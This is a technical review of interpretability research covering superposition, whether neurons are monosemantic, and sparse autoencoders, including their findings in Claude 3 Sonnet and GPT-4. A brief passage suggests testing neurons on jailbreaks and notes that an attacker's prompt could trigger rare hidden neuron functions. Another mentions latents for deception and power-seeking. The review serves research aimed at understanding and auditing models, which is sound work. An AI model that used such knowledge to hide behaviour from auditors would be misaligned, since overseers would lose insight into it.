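*Compressed Computation* (2025) observes that the computation in early toy models was largely trivial, so these models showed little about how a layer computes new features from overlapping ones.

One exception was a network that Elhage and colleagues trained to output the absolute value of each of its input features. Computing each absolute value separately takes two ReLU neurons per feature, one for each sign. When the features were sparse, the network instead shared neurons among features. Some neurons also raised the outputs for absent features, but others pushed those outputs below zero, and a final ReLU set them to zero.

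Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, ask how many new features a network can compute this way. In their main task, each new feature is the AND of two input features, such as "French and legal text". The task specifies F such pairs and the order of their outputs. Both inputs and outputs are in superposition.

The limit follows from counting. F outputs can appear in F! different orders, and the weights have to specify the right one, which takes about F log F bits. A layer that connects m neurons to m others has m² weights. With a fixed number of layers and a fixed number of bits per weight, m² must therefore be at least of the order of F log F, so

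- the network needs at least about √(F log F) neurons, and
- m neurons can compute at most about m²/log m features.

For 4,096 neurons, the second expression gives about 1.4 million, ignoring constant factors. The bound holds even if the network may make errors on some inputs. Storing features without computing with them takes exponentially fewer neurons. Adler and Shavit also construct a network that comes close to the limit. It computes every answer exactly with about √F log F neurons when at most two inputs are active. For v active inputs, the number of neurons grows by a factor of about v2ᵛ times a logarithm.

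Shi and colleagues note that the limit applies to an architecture that must be able to carry out every version of the task, depending on its weights. A single function may need far fewer neurons. Hänni and colleagues (2024) found a smaller design for computing all possible pairs, since its weights do not have to record a choice of pairs. In the simplest version, each neuron receives a random subset of the inputs and fires when at least two of them are active. Averaging the outputs of the neurons connected to two given features shows whether both are present. Other active features can also set off some of those neurons, but this is rare enough for the method to work if the inputs are sparse. However, the formula for the required width contains the eighth power of a logarithm, and that factor alone is about 25 billion for a million features.

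Hänni and colleagues also showed that a suitable random layer makes all these ANDs readable without any training. A probe for "French and legal text" can therefore succeed on a network that never learned to use that combination.

### Does training find such solutions?

Braun and colleagues (2025) trained a network that seemed to compute more functions than it had neurons. The network had 50 ReLU neurons and had to apply a ReLU to each of 100 sparse inputs. It did better than a network that handles 50 inputs perfectly and ignores the rest.

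Bhagat and colleagues then found another explanation. A connection that carried the input past the neurons had changed the task by mixing small amounts of the other inputs into each target. When they removed this mixing, the advantage disappeared. According to Shi and colleagues, the evidence comes from single training runs and doesn't fully explain the mechanism, but it was enough to undermine the original interpretation.

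Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, removed the extra connection and changed how training measures errors. With the usual squared error, the network again learned half of the functions and ignored the others. With the fourth power of the error, which gives large errors more weight, it learned all 100 about equally well. Its loss was 28 times lower than that of a network that ignores half the inputs. Every exponent they tried above 2, from 2.5 to 8, gave the same kind of solution.

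They also worked out how the network did it. Each input switches on its own combination of 5 to 7 neurons, and each neuron belongs to 10 to 12 combinations. When they moved the activations produced by one input onto another input's neurons, the strongest output always switched to the one for the second input. A simplified network described by the combinations and three numbers came within 13% of the original's loss. The outputs are somewhat too small, which limits the interference from shared neurons.

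This is good evidence that training can produce computation in superposition, at least in a one-layer network trained on an artificial task. It also shows that the result depends heavily on the loss. Language models are trained with neither of these losses, so the experiment doesn't show what their neurons do.

### Weights that connect unrelated features

Someone who had found every feature in a model might hope to read its computation from the connections between them. The strength of a direct connection, called a virtual weight, depends on how much the direction one feature writes to the residual stream overlaps with the direction another part of the model reads. When the stream carries many features, unrelated directions overlap too, which creates weights between unrelated features. These are called interference weights if they are irrelevant to the model's behaviour or make it worse.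 *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) describes them as a central obstacle to understanding a model's computation in general, rather than on one example.

Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) at Anthropic then looked for interference weights in a trained language model, in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*. The model was a transformer with one layer, 2.9 million parameters and a residual stream of 256 dimensions. They replaced its MLP layer with a transcoder, a sparse network trained to imitate the layer, and kept the transcoder's errors as a separate correction. The resulting model has about 331 million virtual weights between tokens, positions, latents and outputs.

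Each weight has two scores. Effectiveness measures how much removing the weight changes the model's output probabilities, for better or worse. Helpfulness is the average increase in prediction error when the weight is removed, so a harmful weight has a negative score.

In one example, the model has to complete the word ACETYLCHOLINE after the token "IN". The largest direct weight from "IN" is to the output "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. This weight can only do harm, though usually very little, because other parts of the model outweigh it. It is about a thousand times less effective than the most effective weights from "IN". The weight to the correct ending, "E", ranks second in effectiveness. This example does not depend on the transcoder, since it involves only the model's own tokens and outputs.

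Across the model, both helpful and harmful weights occurred at all sizes. Large weights are sometimes the right ones to look at. For example, a latent for Chinese text had its largest weights on pieces of Chinese characters. But effectiveness was a better guide than size to whether a weight was helpful. The most effective weights were overwhelmingly helpful, while those of middling effectiveness were a mix of helpful and harmful.

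Turner and colleagues found that deleting the least effective 70% of weights raised the model's prediction error by only 0.01 nats, compared with a total error of about 3.4. Deleting 85% raised the error by less than 0.1. That still leaves about 50 million weights, many more than the model has parameters. In a random sample, 47.6% of weights had a positive helpfulness score, so even a better way of finding the harmful ones would leave a long list. However, they estimate that 2.4% of the weights account for 90% of the total helpfulness. They suspect that a different choice of features would give a simpler description, but they haven't found one.

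Both scores are averages over text like the model's training data. A weight between two features that never occur together in that text would score close to zero, and an auditor could reasonably leave it out when explaining the model's ordinary behaviour. But the weight is still in the model, and it could affect the output when an unusual input activates both features.

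## Do the neurons of real networks mix unrelated concepts?

By 2023, much of the interpretability field had concluded that the neurons of real networks mix unrelated concepts. In autumn 2026, several researchers argued that the field had misread its own evidence, and the dispute remains unresolved.

### Why researchers gave up on neurons

The best-known evidence came from InceptionV1, an image classifier that Google researchers introduced in 2014. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, showed that one neuron in its later layers responded both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. They also traced the connections of a car-detecting neuron, which responded to windows at the top and wheels at the bottom. In the next layer, the car signal went into several neurons that mainly detected dogs. Olah and colleagues interpreted this as superposition, meaning that the network stored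 the car feature in a combination of dog neurons, from which later layers could recover it. The mixing did not seem to be a failure to learn what a car is, because the network had already built a clean car detector.

The early evidence from language models was more mixed. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee and colleagues (2023) trained probes limited to a few neurons of a layer, sometimes just one. They looked for more than 100 features in seven models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In the middle layers, single neurons seemed dedicated to broad features such as "this text is French". In the early layers, the probes could read many features only from combinations of neurons, each of which also responded to other things.

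Two attempts to rate neurons individually gave worse results. In a 2023 OpenAI project, GPT-4 wrote a short explanation of each neuron in an older language model, then tried to predict the neuron's activations from the explanation alone. About 1.7% of neurons counted as interpretable by the most generous measure. The same year, a human rater at Anthropic scored neurons from a small one-layer model on a scale of up to 14. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it.

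These scores depend on the rater as well as the neuron. A neuron with a simple function that the rater fails to spot gets the same low score as one that mixes unrelated concepts. Most researchers still concluded that they should first translate activations into other units, usually the latents of a sparse autoencoder, and study those.

### Circuits made of neurons

If a model spread each feature over many neurons, explaining one of its behaviours should take far more neurons than latents. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this on circuits, which are sets of units that together produce one behaviour. They estimated each neuron's effect on the output from gradients, which measure how much the output would change if the neuron's activation changed slightly. They then kept the neurons with the largest effects.

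The circuits were about as sparse in neurons as in sparse autoencoder latents. Around a hundred neurons were enough to control whether a model made its verbs agree with their subjects. In another task, the model had to name the capital of the state containing a given city. Arora and colleagues found small groups of neurons that handled single steps of this task, such as going from the city to the state, and they could change the model's answer by changing those neurons' activations.

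This removes one reason for preferring latents, but it doesn't show that each neuron has only one function. A neuron could contribute to verb agreement and do something unrelated on other texts, and a circuit for verb agreement would not reveal the second function.

### The old examples, read again

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata's essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* returned to the original examples and brought the claim that neurons mostly have one job to a wide audience. Cammarata had co-written *Zoom In* and started the OpenAI rating project, so the essay argues against its author's earlier conclusions. Cammarata presents it as informal research and a working hypothesis.

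Cammarata now works at Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability. The podcast Latent Space describes Goodfire's enterprise customers and a $150 million funding round that valued the company at $1.25 billion. OpenAI has held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, and OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye*. Goodfire stands to gain if people believe that models are easy to read. This doesn't count against the results, but it makes checks by outsiders important.

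Cammarata now thinks that the cat-and-car neuron responds to a V shape that cat faces and car fronts share, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a digest of an MIT Technology Review article titled *"We were looking at it wrong"*. If so, the neuron detects a single feature, and it looked like a mixture because researchers had compared it with a list of objects rather than shapes. Probes of the Othello network failed at first for a similar reason. But you still can't tell from this neuron whether the network has seen a car.

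The rereading of the car-to-dog circuit challenges superposition more directly. Storing a car feature in a combination of dog neurons is useful only if some later neuron reads that combination, and Cammarata reports that none does. The essay explains the connections as ordinary generalisation and composition. Cammarata never saw another such circuit and knows of no second published case.

Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 using methods researchers have since found to help deep layers learn better. Almost none of the neurons in the original network's last layer were easy to interpret. According to the essay, this was because problems in the architecture made the later layers overflow. In the retrained network, which had the same size and training data, 99–100% of the last layer's neurons were easy to interpret.

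A further experiment varied the size of the network by a factor of 300. Superposition predicts that a smaller network will pack more unrelated concepts into each neuron. Cammarata found instead that neurons in smaller networks covered broader concepts. For example, a small network might have one neuron for all cars, while a large one has separate neurons for particular kinds.

That is good evidence about InceptionV1, but it is unclear how far it extends to language models, because InceptionV1's task is much smaller. InceptionV1 has to distinguish 1,000 classes of image, and its last layer has 1,024 neurons. A network that runs short of neurons for this task can merge similar classes and still be roughly right. Merging might cause more errors in a language model, which has to keep many facts about similar people and places separate.

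Evidence from another image classifier supports the opposite conclusion. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* compares the neurons of AlexNet, a network from 2012, with its principal components, the perpendicular directions along which its activations vary most. The principal components reflected the network's function more completely than the neurons did and were easier to understand. However, a layer never has more principal components than neurons, so this result suggests rotated features more than crowded ones. AlexNet predates the architectural changes that Cammarata credits, so both findings could be correct.

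### Counting a neuron's jobs

Most current language models use a more complicated neuron than the ReLU kind. It computes two readings of the residual stream h, a gate reading g·h and an "up" reading u·h, and combines them:

a = SiLU(g·h) × (u·h).

SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and maps large negative ones to nearly zero. With a gate reading of 3 and an up reading of −2, the activation a is about −5.7. With a gate reading of −3 instead, it is only about 0.3. The neuron adds a·w to the residual stream, where w is its output vector, which is the same for every input. It can therefore push strongly along w or against it. Cammarata calls the two signs of a the neuron's poles and counts them separately.

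In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, Cammarata estimated that

- about 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots,
- about 7% have two related jobs, and
- about 2–4% are not yet understood.

The model has 64 layers of 25,600 neurons each. At two poles per neuron, that is about 3.3 million poles, so even the last group would contain roughly 65,000 to 130,000 of them.

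Counting each neuron's positive and negative poles separately makes the neurons look less mixed. A neuron that fires positively for chess and negatively for weddings is counted as two poles with one concept each, even though it is the antipodal pair from the toy model, the simplest case of superposition. A network in which every pole represented exactly one feature could still represent twice as many features as it has neurons.

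The percentages also depend on how weak an activation has to be before the rater ignores it. According to Cammarata, counting weak activations mostly adds related things. For example, one neuron responds most strongly to Donald Trump, and more weakly to MAGA hats and people connected with Trump. Another responds to the Titanic, and more weakly to other voyages and steam engines. When only strong activations counted, about 97% of the poles in some small samples were free of arbitrary mixtures. Some apparent second functions were mistakes by the tool. The Titanic neuron, for instance, fired on texts that seemed to have nothing to do with ships, but in many of them the next word was "boat", and the tool had only used the words before it.

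Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixtures to what the essay calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron learns during training to detect things related to what it already detects, then things related to those. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy", and later "do it yourself", a phrase that doesn't contain "iy". The first and last triggers look unrelated in the finished neuron, but its training history shows how one led to the other.

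Under recursive generalisation, unlike superposition, the features a neuron responds to are related. Under superposition, a network could have paired its features in many almost equally good ways, so knowing one of a neuron's features is little help in predicting the others. Even in the original InceptionV1 architecture, which still produces messy deep layers, Cammarata followed the neurons that were hardest to interpret through training and found that they had spread to related features.

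A sceptic could reply that people are good at finding links after the fact. Cats and cars share a shape, and rivers and money share the word "bank". A control would be to merge the descriptions of two neurons chosen at random and ask the same raters whether the result looks like natural growth. If they often said yes, the 90% estimate would mostly reflect how readily the raters find links. Records of training are better evidence, since they establish the order of the steps before anyone interprets them. But even a neuron with a sensible history fires both for "iy" and for "do it yourself", and an observer can't tell from its value alone which of them is present.

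### Which activations matter

Three weeks after the essay, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reported measurements from a different model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Cammarata is one of the paper's five authors, all at Goodfire. The model is a mixture of experts. Many of its MLP neurons are in separate groups called experts, and a router picks a few experts for each token.

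They first set the weakest activations to zero. Removing 92.2% of the activations in the chosen experts raised the model's prediction error, or loss, by 2.9%. For a model with a loss of 2 nats per token, that would be an increase of about 0.06, so the model would typically give the correct next token a probability about 6% lower than before. Most of a neuron's influence came from activations in the top 3% or bottom 3% of its range.

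Next they examined what each neuron does when it fires strongly. They traced which earlier neurons drove each firing and which later neurons used it, then grouped similar cases into modes. Most neurons had either a single mode or one that was overwhelmingly more important than the rest. One neuron for Colorado, for example, had a rare second mode for tornadoes. They accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, and their claim about a "majority" of neurons is weaker than the essay's claim about 90% of them.

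Finally, AI agents experimented on neurons and wrote descriptions of them in ordinary language, which Tigges and colleagues tested in three ways:

- **Detection.** A model that had only the description could tell passages on which the neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy.
- **Simulation.** They switched the neuron off and replaced its strong activations with values predicted from the description. This repaired 73% of the damage that such a replacement could have repaired.
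- **Synthesis.** From the description, a model could write text that made the neuron fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

Detection is the easiest of these tests. A passage about Denver differs from a random passage in many ways, so a vague description would often be enough to tell them apart. Telling a passage about Colorado from one about Utah would be harder. Simulation is more demanding because the predicted values have to work inside the model. With simulation, about a quarter of the repairable damage remained.

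### Does the sparsity hold in other models?

inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the first measurement on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. The test fixed the allowed rise in loss at the same 2.9% and asked how many neurons each model had to keep on each token.

In all four families of dense models (those without experts), larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons for each token. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5% while the total number of neurons grew 36-fold, so the number needed for each token still rose about twentyfold.

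| Family | Model sizes | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 |

Tigges and colleagues at Goodfire kept 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts, or 7.8%. That figure also leaves out the model's shared expert, which processes every token and which they did not prune. When inneratom-ai counted the shared expert as well, the share of neurons kept rose to about 18%. Ranking all the active neurons together lowered it to 12%.

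The same post points out that neurons inside an expert can look more selective than they are. If the router sends an expert mostly computer code, its neurons will seem to respond only to code, even if they would also respond to poetry. In two other mixture-of-experts models, grouping the tokens with a standard clustering algorithm made the neurons look almost as selective as grouping them by the router's choices did, so much of the apparent selectivity in those models came from the sorting. The same may not be true of Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on what the token is, and inneratom-ai had not yet run the check there.

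A nearly complete account of how the largest Gemma 3 model processes one token would have to describe 286,000 neurons. At ten words per neuron, it would run to almost three million words. These counts do not show that neurons mix concepts, since each neuron could still have a single clear function.

Another reply, from testingthewaters (2026) in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, is that results from ordinary documents are of limited use because people want interpretability mainly for situations that nobody has tested. The post recommends testing on gibberish, patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt itself, tokens known to cause strange behaviour, system prompts and jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. This matters in practice because a neuron may have a second function that ordinary text rarely triggers. If that function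 appears once in a billion tokens, a sample of ten million tokens has about a 99% chance of missing it, while an attacker's prompt might trigger it every time.

### What a neuron writes

Most earlier work judged neurons by the texts that make them fire. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), Jasmine Shone and Lisa Dunlap, working at Anthropic, instead asked what each neuron adds to the residual stream.

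To put an output vector into words, they used the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, a technique that Anthropic had introduced earlier in 2026. Elie, in *J-space, open models*, gives a plain account of how it works. One nudges the residual stream slightly at some layer and records how the stream at the final layer moves. Averaging this response over many texts and positions gives a matrix J, which describes the layer's typical influence on the end of the computation. To read a vector v, one computes

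scores = U J v,

where U is the matrix that the model itself uses to turn its final vector into a score for every token. If the highest scores go to "John" and similar tokens, then adding v generally makes the model more likely to say "John".

Whether a neuron seems to mix unrelated concepts can depend on whether we look at its inputs or its output. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires for a question about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for one about the author of the fourth Gospel. Judged by its inputs, it mixes computer security with the New Testament, but its output adds "John" in both cases. An automated description of when the neuron fires did not mention the name.

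Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron wrote two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. Facts were still spread out, since making the model get one wrong usually required changing many neurons, but those neurons generally stood for concepts related to the fact. This resembles the compositional code for coloured shapes.

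The 1% figure and the 2023 ratings measure different things. Knowing what the John neuron adds may be enough to explain why the model output "John", but predicting when the model will do so also requires knowing what activates the neuron, which has at least two triggers.

The lens can describe a vector only by its effect on tokens, so it may miss a contribution that affects the model in another way, such as by changing where a later layer attends. Since J is an average, it can also hide effects that occur only in particular contexts. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that some positions in a text add a lot of noise to the average. Their improved version groups similar activations, computes a matrix for each group and then combines the matrices, mostly by discarding the groups that give poor readings.

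If neurons are readable, they should also be useful. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) chose neurons by their triggers and J-lens readings, with no extra training. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than a search for keywords or similar passages, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Adding the neurons' output vectors to the residual stream steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did.

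### Clean neurons in a crowded stream

Even if every neuron represented only one concept, a transformer could still contain a lot of superposition. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers of 14,336 neurons each. Every neuron adds a multiple of its output vector to a residual stream with 4,096 dimensions, so there are 112 output vectors per dimension. Some neurons may write nearly the same thing, so this does not prove that the stream holds more features than dimensions. But if even a tenth of the output vectors represented separate features, their directions would have to overlap.

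Linda Linsefors, who has worked on toy models of computation in superposition, argues in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* (2026) that networks near full capacity probably have something like superposition in the residual stream and none in the MLP neurons. She gives four reasons. Superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. The residual stream needs compression much more than the MLP neurons do. A network could use some kind of error correction against the interference, but this probably wouldn't be worthwhile. A method that decomposes a model's weights found fewer active parts in the MLP layers than there are neurons.

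These reasons concern what would be efficient, so there can be exceptions. In experiments by Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, a small network learned to compute with shared neurons when its loss heavily penalized large errors. It is not known whether anything in the training of a language model has a similar effect.

Dan Balsam, Goodfire's chief technology officer, takes a similar view of where neurons are useful. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, he described MLP layers as already fairly sparse and tractable, but expected the residual stream and attention to each need other tools. To find out what a model represents between its MLP layers, researchers would therefore still have to separate overlapping directions.

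### Facts and definitions

MIT Technology Review published the best-known criticisms of Cammarata's essay on October 19, 2026, before the measurements by Tigges and colleagues and by Shone and Dunlap. *Media Monitor* summarises the criticisms. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch and said it did not make the underlying problems any easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how the leading models work, and objected that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but not a significant update to the big picture. Cammarata acknowledged that some people had taken the claims too far, and that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question.

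Figures from several models have somewhat weakened the charge that the essay was a hunch, but they hardly affect Hilton's objection. His 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% measure different things and could both be roughly right. Someone could know the main function of nearly every neuron and still be unable to explain how a few hundred thousand of them together produced an answer. Hinton and colleagues gave much the same warning about hand-wired networks in 1986.

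Experiments could settle several of the disagreements. Anyone with the weights of InceptionV1 can check whether a later neuron reads the car signal from the dog neurons. Independent raters can test the 90% estimate, and inneratom-ai has announced a study that will do so. Researchers can measure whether the jobs that share a neuron are more closely related than jobs paired at random, a question on which superposition and recursive generalisation make different predictions. They can also test how much removing a model's weak activations reduces its performance, both on average and on hard or unusual inputs.

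Other disagreements would remain even if everyone had the same data. People can agree on every activation of the John neuron and still disagree about whether it has one function or two. The same is true of a neuron that responds to a V shape, or one that responds to similar idioms in two languages. Cammarata doubts that much in interpretability depends on how such cases are classified, and cares more about why things share a neuron. Tigges and colleagues try to avoid the problem by asking what a neuron computes before asking whether the texts that activate it have similar meanings.

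Counting a neuron's concepts is less useful to an auditor than testing whether a description of the neuron predicts its behaviour on inputs the describer never saw. The description "detects a V shape" could pass this test where "detects cats" fails, even though "cat" is the more familiar concept.

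## How do sparse autoencoders separate features, and what have they found?

Even if most neurons are readable, an observer still needs a way to find feature directions in the residual stream, which has no natural axes. Since 2023, the best-known tool for this has been the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that learns to rebuild a model's activation vectors from a large set of units called latents, with only a few active for each vector. Each latent's direction in activation space is an estimate of a feature direction.

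### The method, step by step

Researchers first run the model on a large amount of text and record the activation vector h at one layer for every token. The SAE's encoder turns each vector into a list of latents:

z = ReLU(Wₑ(h − b) + bₑ).

Each row of Wₑ is a linear probe for one latent. The list bₑ holds one bias per latent, and b is a constant vector that the SAE subtracts from every input. The SAE then rebuilds the activation vector by adding up the directions of the active latents:

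h′ = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …,

where each direction d has length 1. Training adjusts the probes, directions and constants to minimise the average of

|h − h′|² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + …).

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty on the total size of the latents, weighted by λ.

Without the penalty, an SAE with twice as many latents as dimensions could copy every vector perfectly without learning anything useful, by giving each axis one latent for positive values and another for negative values. The penalty favors latents along directions that the data often follow. For example, if French text at strength 1 produces the vector (0.71, 0.71), two latents along the axes have a total size of 1.41, while a single latent along the French direction has a size of 1.

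Fixing the length of each direction stops the SAE from reducing the penalty by halving every latent and doubling every direction, which would leave the reconstruction unchanged. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) instead multiplies each latent by the length of its direction before computing the penalty.

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) preferred this simple encoder to stronger sparse coding algorithms because it can handle billions of activation vectors. It also resembles an MLP layer, so it is less likely to recover features that the model itself cannot access.

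### Choosing which latents are active

The penalty has a side effect known as shrinkage. Suppose a single latent accounts for an activation vector, and its true strength is s. Training then favours the strength z that minimises (s − z)² + λz, which is z = s − λ/2. This is λ/2 too low, and a feature weaker than λ/2 is given a strength of zero.

The ReLU encoder also uses the same bias to determine whether a latent is active and how strongly. Interference often gives an absent feature a small positive reading. Lowering the bias removes this false reading, but it reduces the readings of features that are present by the same amount. Two widely used variants avoid this by determining which latents are active separately from estimating their strength.

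*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) uses TopK, which keeps the k largest readings and sets the others to zero. Since k fixes the number of active latents, training needs no sparsity penalty. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) uses JumpReLU, which gives each latent its own threshold, sets readings below it to zero and leaves those above it unchanged. JumpReLU still needs a sparsity penalty, but on the number of active latents rather than the size of their readings.

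The table shows what each rule does with the readings of four latents. In the first case the first two features are present, and in the second case only the first one is. The other positive readings are interference.

| Rule | Two features present | One feature present |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 1.2, 0.9, 0.3, 0.2 | 1.2, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 |
| ReLU with biases lowered by 0.3 | 0.9, 0.6, 0, 0 | 0.9, 0, 0, 0 |
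| TopK with k = 2 | 1.2, 0.9, 0, 0 | 1.2, 0.3, 0, 0 |
| JumpReLU with thresholds of 0.5 | 1.2, 0.9, 0, 0 | 1.2, 0, 0, 0 |

TopK gets the second case wrong because it has to keep two latents for every token. A later variant, BatchTopK, sets only the average number of latents kept per token across a batch.

JumpReLU is harder to train. A tiny change in a threshold usually doesn't affect the loss on a given token, so ordinary training gives no indication of whether to raise or lower the threshold. But it does affect the average loss over many tokens, and Rajamanoharan and colleagues estimate this effect from the tokens whose readings are close to the threshold.

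In tests on Google's Gemma 2 9B, using SAEs with about 131,000 latents, JumpReLU SAEs rebuilt activations at least as accurately as TopK SAEs at the same sparsity, and more accurately than an earlier design, the Gated SAE. However, human and automated raters found the latents of all three about equally easy to interpret.

### Right directions, wrong strengths

An SAE can get feature strengths wrong even if it has found exactly the right directions. In the earlier example, the directions for French, legal text and verse are 120 degrees apart. If the encoder uses these directions as its probes, with no biases, a French legal text with both features at strength 1 again produces values of 0.5, 0.5 and 0. The right latents are active, but the reconstructed vector is only half as long as h.

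Sparse optimisation instead searches for the strengths with the smallest total magnitude that reproduce h exactly. Because the three directions add up to zero, the exact answers are (1 + t, 1 + t, t) for any number t. If strengths cannot be negative, the search selects t = 0, which gives the correct 1, 1, 0. If negative strengths were allowed, it would select t = −1, which gives 0, 0, −1, a negative amount of verse instead of French and legal text.

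No other choice of probes and biases would fix the one-pass encoder. The French latent would have to output 1 for French alone, French with legal text, and French with verse. Adding legal text or verse must therefore not change its reading, so its probe must be perpendicular to both of their directions. In a plane, the only such probe is zero, which cannot detect French. TopK and JumpReLU have the same problem because they pass on the readings of active latents unchanged.

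Real layers have many more dimensions, so most overlaps between directions are much smaller. Gao and colleagues still found a measurable effect when they kept an SAE's directions and its choice of active latents, then searched for the best strengths. The new strengths noticeably improved both the reconstruction and the model's predictions from it, for ReLU and TopK alike. They tended to be higher than the original strengths with ReLU, as expected from shrinkage, but not with TopK.

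### A one-layer model

Bricken and colleagues studied a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on 8 billion activation vectors from these neurons, and examined the SAE with 4,096 latents most closely.

The researchers named latents by looking at the texts that activated them and the tokens that each latent made more likely. For a few latents, they could also test the name independently. One latent appeared to respond to Arabic script, which a program can recognise from the characters. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent was active, and 98% of those on which it was strongly active. No single neuron responded specifically to Arabic script, and the closest one responded to a mixture of non-English languages.

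In this study, the median neuron scored 0 on a scale of up to 14, and the median latent scored 12. One rater scored both without knowing which units were neurons. The samples covered the whole range of activation strengths, because many polysemantic neurons appear to respond to a single feature if one examines only their strongest activations. However, the rater was one of the paper's authors and scored only 162 neurons and latents in total.

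Automated ratings gave the same ranking. Anthropic's model Claude wrote a description of each unit, then used it to predict the unit's activations on new text. It did significantly better for latents than for neurons. It also used the descriptions to judge whether a unit would make a given token more likely. It was right 74% of the time for latents and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing.

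Switching off the Arabic latent made the model worse at predicting Arabic script. Holding latents at a high value made the model generate text that fitted their descriptions.

SAEs might pick up patterns in the text that have little to do with what the model has learned. To check this, Bricken and colleagues shuffled the model's weights and trained another SAE on the shuffled model's activations. Many of the new latents responded to a single token, and the researchers could make little sense of the rest. They also trained a second transformer from a different random start and found a latent for Arabic script there too. Its activations had a correlation of 0.91 with those of the Arabic-script latent from the first transformer.

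Some latents represented distinctions that nobody had been looking for. Three of them responded to base64, a way of writing any data as letters, digits and a few symbols. One responded more to letters and another more to digits. The third responded to base64 strings that decode to ordinary text, a pattern that was not obvious at first.

### Claude 3 Sonnet

Templeton and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model Anthropic released in March 2024. They trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on the residual stream halfway through the model. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active on a token. About 65% of the latents in the largest SAE were dead, meaning they never fired in a sample of 10 million tokens, which left about 12 million in use.

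There were too many latents to inspect them all, so the researchers searched for interesting ones using prompts about particular topics, and Claude wrote labels for them. Claude 3 Opus, a larger model, then rated how well the activating texts matched a description, from 0 to 3. It rated strong activations as highly consistent with the descriptions for four latents, which had been chosen because they were easy to describe. A comparison of 100 random latents with 100 random neurons is better evidence about the typical latent, and it found that the latents were easier to describe on average.

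One latent responded to text about the Golden Gate Bridge in English and several other languages, and to images of the bridge, although the SAE was trained only on activations from text. When the researchers set this latent to ten times its highest natural value, Claude described itself as the bridge.

Their tests of another latent show how to narrow down a description. It fired on the misspelt variable name "rihgt" in Python and two other programming languages, but not on "rihgt" in an English sentence. It also fired on other programming errors, such as division by zero. Setting it to a high value on correct code made the model predict an error message, and setting it to a large negative value on faulty code made the model predict the output of the corrected program.

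Setting a latent to several times its natural maximum can show that its direction affects the output, but this is weak evidence about what the direction does in ordinary use. Switching off a latent that is active at its natural strength tests this more directly. Templeton and colleagues did so while the model completed the sentence "The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is". The five latents with the largest effect on the answer (Sacramento) represented Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers, which include the intermediate steps a person might use. The researchers call the example somewhat cherry-picked, and they found no such steps for some other prompts.

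The most active latents were often not the most important ones. The California latent was the 97th most active on this prompt, and only three of the ten most active latents were among the ten with the largest effect. A list of the most active latents can therefore mislead readers about why a model gave an answer.

The SAEs also contained latents for power-seeking and security flaws in code. They contained latents for deception too, as Elhage and colleagues had expected. Templeton and colleagues warn that the existence of such a latent shows little about how dangerous a model is, and recommend studying when it becomes active.

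### GPT-4

A few weeks later, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI published an SAE for GPT-4 with 16 million latents. They trained the SAE on 40 billion tokens. It used TopK and had far fewer dead latents, about 7%. To reduce the number of dead latents, they started training with each latent's probe pointing in the same direction as the latent itself, and they trained dead latents to reconstruct what the active ones missed. Without such measures, up to 90% of latents died in their tests.

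People who looked at random activations recognised the pattern behind many latents, but Gao and colleagues report that a large fraction of those activations, especially in GPT-4, did not yet have a single clear meaning. They also took 61 known distinctions, such as the language of a text, and found the single latent that best predicted each one. These predictions improved as the SAE trained, although it was trained without the labels.

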